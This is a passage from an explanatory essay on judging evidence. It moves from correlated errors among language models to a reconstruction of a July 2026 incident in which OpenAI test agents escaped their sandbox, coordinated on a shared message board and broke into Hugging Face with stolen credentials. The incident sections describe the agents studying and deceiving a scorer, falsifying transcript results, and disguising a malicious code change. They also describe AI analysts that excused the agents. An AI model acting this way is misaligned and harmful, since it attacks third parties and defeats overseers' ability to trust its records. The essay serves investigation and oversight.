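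How closely models are related also matters, since Kim and colleagues found more matching mistakes between models with the same base architecture. But this doesn't fully explain why models answer alike. On Colombian law, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models generally answered like others of similar ability.

Any model is also prone to certain wrong answers. Part of the correlation in the November test came from a common statistical mistake, confusing how a factor relates to an outcome by itself with how it relates when other factors are held fixed. On questions about Colombian law, models tended to avoid "none of the above" and choose a specific option that sounded plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by measuring how often the wrong answers of all the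 other models match on each question. It counts two models as specially related only if their wrong answers match more often than that.

The format of a test can also create shared mistakes. When Ding shuffled the options, the two GPT models he tested still chose option D too rarely, whatever answer it contained. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that, apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain letters, but this pattern came mainly from one very small model.

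The chance that *M* models all give the same wrong answer is the chance that all of them are wrong, multiplied by the chance that their wrong answers then match. Hard questions can explain why models fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for ordinary programs, but difficulty alone does not explain why the wrong answers match. Suppose four models all fail on 10 per cent of questions, and each then independently picks the most popular wrong answer with probability 0.5. All four will pick it on about 0.6 per cent of questions. If that probability is 0.9, they will do so on about 6.6 per cent, although the questions are no harder to get right.

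Question difficulty does not seem to be the main reason models make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), allowing for difficulty removed at most 35 per cent of the extra variation that correlated errors cause, and usually less than 15 per cent. This result is weak evidence, because the models themselves rated the difficulty, and they rated nearly everything easy.

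Flawed answer keys are a more serious problem for tests of the best models. If the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will appear to share a mistake. If 2 per cent of the answers in a key are wrong, they can account for up to half the apparent mistakes of a model that is marked wrong on 4 per cent of questions, but at most a twentieth for a model that is marked wrong on 40 per cent. This could be part of the reason Kim, Goel and their colleagues found more shared error among more accurate models.

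Some test questions and answer keys show signs of flaws. In Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, all four models got the same six of 46 questions wrong, including one where the key gave B and every model answered D. One option in the Colombian test read "thirty percent (10%)". But when Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the 5.5 per cent of Fermi questions with suspect answers, the models' shared error changed by only about 5 per cent.

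### When different models do help

Checking an answer with a second model usually detects errors better than rerunning the first. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports tests on general-knowledge questions in which a more accurate model checked a weaker one. In every reported pairing, the second model's disagreement distinguished wrong answers from right ones better than variation among ten runs of the first model did.

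Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports the strongest results for voting. Four models from different companies answered 30 competition mathematics problems once each, and their vote was right on 70 per cent. A vote among 32 runs of one of them was right on 43 per cent. When panels were matched for size and average accuracy, different models still beat repeated runs by at least 12 points. Errors correlated at 0.68 between runs of one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between families. Even 0.47 is far from independence, but the wrong answers seldom matched because they could be any of a thousand numbers.

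When all four models agreed on an answer, they were right 99.5 per cent of the time on a broader set of mathematics problems, but only 77 per cent of the time on graduate-level science questions. Liu found that the unanimous mistakes in science often came from a convention every model followed, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

Across all 455 possible trios from 15 models, Chen found that the majority vote was on average less accurate than the trio's best member, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. When the models were about equally accurate, mixing them beat repeated runs of the best one by about 2.7 percentage points. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (November 2026) reported that a second model could correct a weaker one's majority answers, but found no advantage over using the better model alone.

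These results conflict less than they seem to. A varied panel helps if its members are about equally good and make different mistakes, or if nobody knows which member is best. As with Laplace's numbered tickets, the investigator should ask an open question, such as what started the fire, without offering a list of causes.

All the models may fail on the same question more often when they have no answer options to choose from. Chen gave several models the same 79 science questions with and without options. At least one model answered each question correctly with the options, but every model failed on ten of the questions without them. Some of the correct multiple-choice answers were probably lucky guesses. When models all get an open question wrong, their answers may at least contradict each other, which would warn the investigator that something is wrong.

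### Scoring models by how well they predict each other

All these tests need a list of correct answers, which an investigator seldom has. Peer prediction scores answers without one. A third model predicts model B's answer, first without seeing model A's answer and then after seeing it. Model A scores well if its answer improves the prediction. If B answers honestly, a true answer from A should usually help more than an invented one.

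*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tested whether peer-prediction scores favour honest answers. The researchers trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then used the scores to train it back towards accuracy, without telling it which answers were correct. The scores rewarded honest answers over deceptive ones. Scores based on a tiny model's predictions worked better than direct marking by a judge about 50 times larger. This is promising for investigators, who may have to check a model more capable than any they can trust.

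However, this experiment does not show that the method would catch a model that is usually honest and lies only about one incident. The method may also fail if several models share a reason to lie, or have learned the same falsehood from the same web pages. Each model's answer would then make the others' answers easier to predict, so all of them would score well.

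## Comparing AI agents' reports and records after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 investigators had to reconstruct what hundreds of AI agents had done together. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, giving commands to a computer and reading the results. Most of these agents were copies of one model, had read each other's messages, and aimed to deceive the program they thought was marking their work, so their agreement was weak evidence. Investigators could compare the agents' statements with records from several companies, but many of those came from OpenAI, which had made the agents.

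### Reports, transcripts and outside records

Suppose the boatyard asks an AI agent to copy its gate records to a storage company, and the agent reports that it has done so. The transcript of the agent's run should show the command it gave, the result and perhaps the reasoning it wrote. The storage company's log, which the agent doesn't control, should show whether the files arrived.

If the transcript contains no copying command, either the report is false or the transcript is incomplete. If the transcript shows the command and the message "copy complete", it agrees with the report. But the agent wrote the report after reading that message, so the report adds no evidence to the transcript, just as Idris's reading of the bar clock added none to Marta's. The storage company's log adds evidence because it has a different origin.

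An agent's written reasoning is part of the transcript, but it is still the agent's own account of why it acted. Outside systems can record only its actions, so an investigator may be able to check the stated motive only against what the agent did next.

### Six accounts of one break-in

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether they can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and it meant them to work alone and without internet access. In an August technical report, OpenAI said it later found that the agents had left each other messages on a shared server, reached the internet, and broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

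Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. At that point the company knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. Hugging Face then published a detailed timeline, on 27 July according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which should not count as a separate account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and its two investigators worked with one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In September eight people from outside OpenAI and Hugging Face published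 Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which they pieced together from public web links.

| Account | Date in 2026 | Main evidence | Links to the other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, first disclosure | 16 July | more than 17,000 logged events | written before the company knew of OpenAI's role |
| OpenAI, first disclosure | 21 July | OpenAI's preliminary investigation | the two companies had compared findings |
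| Hugging Face, timeline | 27 July | about 17,600 actions | OpenAI contributed to it |
| METR and Redwood Research | 26 August | about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI supplied the data and could redact the text |
| OpenAI, technical report | 26 August | OpenAI's own records | METR's work informed it |
| Swarm traces | 25 September | over 80,000 pieces of code from public links | Hugging Face compared them with its own records |

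The two companies connected their investigations by matching details each had found. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials, which work like passwords, among files its agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. In its technical report, OpenAI treats this match only as evidence of a possible connection. That caution is sensible, because the agents had found some credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. Hugging Face then reported that it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the storage account the agents had used, and an unrelated attacker would be very unlikely to leave both.

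After that, the accounts became less independent. OpenAI said on 28 July that it was contributing to Hugging Face's review of the incident. METR relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details, and OpenAI commented on several of METR's drafts. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. METR and OpenAI may agree about an event only because they read the same record.

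METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the text. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Finding out what was missing

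Accurate transcripts can still mislead investigators if someone has left out the important ones. OpenAI first gave METR about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection cannot show what proportion of agents joined the attack, because agents that stayed out of it are less likely to appear.

METR therefore started from a copy of the message board that OpenAI had supplied. It picked messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. It found the writer's transcript for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI searched more closely and found it for six. OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. In mid-August it supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, which it had chosen with a simple search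 for agents that had used the board. METR already had some of them.

METR repeated the test on this larger collection with 100 messages. An AI analyst found the exact action that had produced the message in 93 cases, identified a probable writer in six more, and could not place the remaining one. METR concluded that agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent of it. With a sample of 100, the share traceable to an exact action across all messages could plausibly be anywhere from 86 to 97 per cent.

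Two of the missing actions belonged to one agent whose working environment had reset, erasing its recent transcript and its memory of that period. It later noticed messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending. If asked whether it wrote them, it could have honestly denied it.

This test can reveal missing transcripts but not deleted messages, because a deleted message can't appear in the sample. To find deletions, investigators have to look in the transcripts for messages that are no longer on the board. METR searched the transcripts for attempts to delete or change messages and found none that had worked. It still could not rule out changes, because agents had gained administrator access to the server by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board.

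The test also does not cover agents that communicated only outside this board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 per cent of the agents' unauthorized messages on that server, and METR's searches suggested that other channels carried only a small minority of the relevant communication.

### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts showed the order of each agent's actions but not their times. METR looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between by assuming that every step took equally long. If an agent saw 10.00 and, twenty steps later, 10.20, METR would place the end of the first step at 10.01. If that step had really taken 15 minutes, the estimate would be 14 minutes too early.

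METR tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. These results probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the known times tended to cluster together, which makes each one easier to estimate.

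METR therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of them, METR believed the agent had seen the time, and those times were right to within seconds. The other ten times were estimates, and they were right to within a few minutes. This is good evidence that the method usually works, but not that large errors are rare. If one estimate in fifty were off by hours, a sample of ten would contain no such error about 82 per cent of the time.

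OpenAI supplied both the exact times and the transcripts, so Hugging Face's records are a useful separate check, at least for large errors. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline puts 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions on 11 July, far more than on any other day. The rate of messages on the agents' board also peaked that day.

The accounts also agree on when the attack ended. OpenAI had told METR that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. Hugging Face reported cutting off access that day, and METR found transcripts in which agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working. One agent saw an error message, decided that the service was probably overloaded, and planned to wait. It had reported the error correctly but misunderstood the cause, which an investigator could learn from Hugging Face.

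### The evidence in public links

The September reconstruction began with evidence that OpenAI had not selected. The agents had used a link-shortening service to create almost a million web addresses containing fragments of code. Swarm traces reassembled more than 80,000 complete pieces of code from the fragments. Hugging Face confirmed that the reassembled code matched artefacts from its own investigation. It had not known about the list of links, which had been public for over two months.

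The matching code makes it very unlikely that the investigators reassembled it wrongly or that the links came from another incident. The match confirms that both collections are genuine. But Hugging Face described the pieces as duplicates of ones it already had, so a piece of code found in both collections should not be counted as evidence of two separate actions. Readers have to rely on Hugging Face for the comparison, because the public data leaves out credentials and details of the company's systems.

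### How many agents took part

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that took part in the attack. The part of Hugging Face's timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) refers to "the agent". These descriptions don't necessarily contradict each other. Hugging Face could see the actions that reached its systems, but from outside, many agents sharing the same credentials may look much like one agent using many computers.

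METR's figure depends on what counts as taking part. An AI classifier read the transcripts and counted agents that had only helped, for instance by searching for exposed Hugging Face credentials. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part, but some may have done so only briefly.

If 700 agents produced 17,600 actions, they averaged about 25 each. Most of the transcripts are extremely long, so Hugging Face's log probably contains only a small part of what the agents did. The company described its total as the number of actions it had been able to recover.

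Swarm traces also reports 700 agents. It appeared a month after METR published the same figure, and agents are hard to count from anonymous links, so the match may not be independent confirmation.

### Small disagreements between METR and OpenAI

The two August reports use much of the same data but differ on several details. METR writes that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials at about 09.40 on 10 July. OpenAI puts the discovery at 09.41 but says there were 14. METR may have counted only the first ones the agent tested. If both figures are meant to be the total number of working credentials found at that moment, at least one is wrong, and the agent's transcript should show which.

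OpenAI and METR also seem to disagree about when the message board began. OpenAI dates the first message after the server was rebuilt to 16.01 on 8 July, while METR dates the main board to about 23.00. But METR reports that the agent behind the main board had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could write to the server, and had made some test entries. OpenAI may have counted one of those tests as a message.

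A third difference, in the share of ExploitGym tasks that seem impossible, is harder to explain. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that about 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever given a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks it used, or 22 per cent. If the developers are right, models must have given correct answers to some impossible tasks. They could have cheated, since OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer. The developers' estimate could also be too high.

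OpenAI reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 22 per cent that no model had solved. This supports METR's view that agents mostly came to the board because they were stuck.

### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

Hugging Face and OpenAI both concluded that the agents had attacked to steal solutions to the test. But METR found that most of the agents were more interested in learning how the program that marks the test worked so that they could deceive it.

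To investigate motives, METR had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
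| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have wanted both information about the scorer and solutions or earlier attempts. The analysts judged that the scorer was the main reason for about 60 per cent of agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent. The accounts therefore conflict over which motive mattered more, but they leave little doubt that both were present.

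Hugging Face could see what the agents took but not their reasoning. An agent might download private data about a benchmark either to find the answers or to study the scorer, so the downloads do little to show which the agents were doing. Swarm traces found that agents had also searched Hugging Face's internal messages for information about their test, but this fits both explanations too.

The agents' existing knowledge is better evidence. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, so an agent that wanted only the answer had no need to break into Hugging Face. But the agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, which gave them a reason to find out how the scorer worked. Some may also have wanted a legitimate solution to copy, which would fit the companies' explanation.

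The agreement between Hugging Face and OpenAI about the models' motive is weaker evidence than it seems. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July gave no motive. OpenAI said on 21 July that the models were looking for solutions, and Hugging Face gave the same explanation six days later in a timeline to which OpenAI had contributed. Hugging Face may have reached this conclusion separately, but the order of events is a reason not to assume that it did.

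METR's explanation is better supported, because it fits the agents' reasoning and the fact that they already had the answers. The percentages are less reliable, because METR did not have time to inspect the classifications carefully and admits that an agent looking for records of earlier attempts might have had either motive.

### Hundreds of agents with one false belief

The agents tried hard to deceive a scorer that they believed checked how they obtained their answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have submitted the answers they had already worked out. They got the mistaken idea from a paper about ExploitGym and repeated it to each other on the board, so an investigator who interviewed hundreds of them would have heard the same confident explanation from nearly all.

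The agents also misjudged how independent they were. The agent that started the main board saw others writing there and concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. METR could see from the other agents' transcripts that they had found the first agent's messages and copied the method.

On another occasion, two agents probably did invent the same thing separately. One set up a personal mailbox on the board late on 9 July, and another did so about five hours later, apparently without having seen the first. Hours after that, a third agent looked at an existing mailbox and wrote that it would use the new convention. The mailboxes look much alike, but METR could often tell copying from separate invention because, unlike editors comparing manuscripts, it had transcripts showing what each agent had read.

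Messages on the board could also be misattributed, because anyone could write under any name. One agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action it had not intended. Some agents then began to use digital signatures. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys and together signed 429 messages. But nothing proved who held a key when it first appeared, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

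### False entries in the transcripts

METR found that at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained results that agents had falsified. The agents were practising ways to deceive the scorer. All the cases METR found were small, easily recognized tests. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have displayed a certain word and then paused, but the transcript shows a different word and no pause.

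The agent's written reasoning revealed what it had done, because the agent noted there with excitement that the real result had not appeared. METR found no sign that agents had falsified their reasoning, perhaps because the agents assumed the scorer would not read it. The investigators could therefore use one part of a transcript to show that another was false, but this would not work if an agent falsified both.

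The true proportion is probably higher than 7 per cent. METR's early search for deception missed all the false results, and a later search missed some by the agent that started the board. Subtle falsifications would be harder to find, but METR argues that if agents had progressed from crude tests to undetectable changes, it should have found some attempts in between.

How convincing this is depends on how good the search was. Suppose five such attempts existed. A search with a 50 per cent chance of catching each one would miss all five about 3 per cent of the time, while a search with a 10 per cent chance would miss all five about 59 per cent of the time.

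OpenAI reported on the same day that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR's finding that agents had altered the transcripts OpenAI gave it seems to contradict this. Both could be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record from the one METR received. Checking this would require comparing both records of the same run, and any differences would show which results the agents had changed.

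As with Horizon's false losses, a tamper-evident log would not reveal these entries, but an outside record might. If a transcript shows an agent sending a harmless request to Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's log shows a different request arriving at that moment, one of the two records is wrong. METR worked mainly from transcripts and board messages, both supplied by OpenAI, so it could make few such comparisons.

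### AI analysts who believed the agents

METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, which was more than they could read themselves. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had also been running GPT-5.6 Sol.

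The analysts made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

A subtler problem, METR found, was that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent, for example, had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and had described the change as temporary diagnostics. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, which METR asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change.

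The approval came from other participants in the attack, so it was not evidence that the change was harmless. The second analyst's opinion was a poor check on the first, since both ran the same model and could share its bias. METR saw no specific sign that the analysts had lied, but it could not rule this out and was not confident it would have noticed.

Hugging Face analysed its own log with a different model, GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers after commercial services refused to process data about a real attack. It did this before it knew that OpenAI's models were involved. Its analysis is therefore less likely to contain the same mistakes as that of METR's analysts. However, different models often share mistakes, and nobody measured how often these two do on this kind of work.

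Some of the analysts' claims are much easier to check than others. If an analyst says that a particular action produced a message, a person can look up both. Even so, an early search found only half of the writers OpenAI later identified in the 15 messages about the attack. Checking a claim about an agent's main motive may require reading an entire transcript, which METR could seldom do. METR thought that people with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but could not have covered as much material in the time available.

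### What the investigation left out

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. They excluded the agents' use of message boards during training, which had begun in May, and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. They also excluded how the behaviour had developed, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI had investigated and responded.

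*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), which appeared in *Fortune* the day the reports were published, highlighted what OpenAI still had not disclosed. METR had suggested in July that such investigations should look for wider patterns and causes in training, and its report lists these among the omissions. METR nevertheless called the access it received an excellent precedent, because OpenAI had brought in outsiders early and kept giving them more data.

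OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the server then, and 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. These are sensible limits for studying the attack, but they leave out much of the evidence about whether OpenAI could have prevented it. OpenAI does discuss earlier and later events in its technical report and says that it is still reviewing its response to such incidents.

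According to OpenAI's report, on 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI adds that when tests resumed in July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the message board. An outside check would have been useful here, because METR did not examine that decision and readers have only OpenAI's account of who knew what.

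Outsiders also came across activity that METR could hardly study, because it had seen only one transcript from before the server's data were wiped on 6 July. In September, three of the people who wrote Swarm traces learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their own company's product in June.

A company may overlook relevant records even if it isn't trying to hide them. Anthropic discovered a fourth incident of its own only while gathering transcripts for METR. Asking a company for a complete set of records can therefore lead it to find something it missed, even before the outside investigator has read any of them, whereas asking only for transcripts of the known incidents might not.

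Both companies have since given outside investigators more regular access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

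Investigators already inside a company may notice missing records sooner than METR did in July, when it had to discover the gaps and then ask for more data. However, the agreed scope of their investigation can still keep them from the most important evidence. METR now works inside both companies, so its findings about them may share the same weaknesses. For example, if its AI analysts tend to excuse the agents they read about, they could do so at both.
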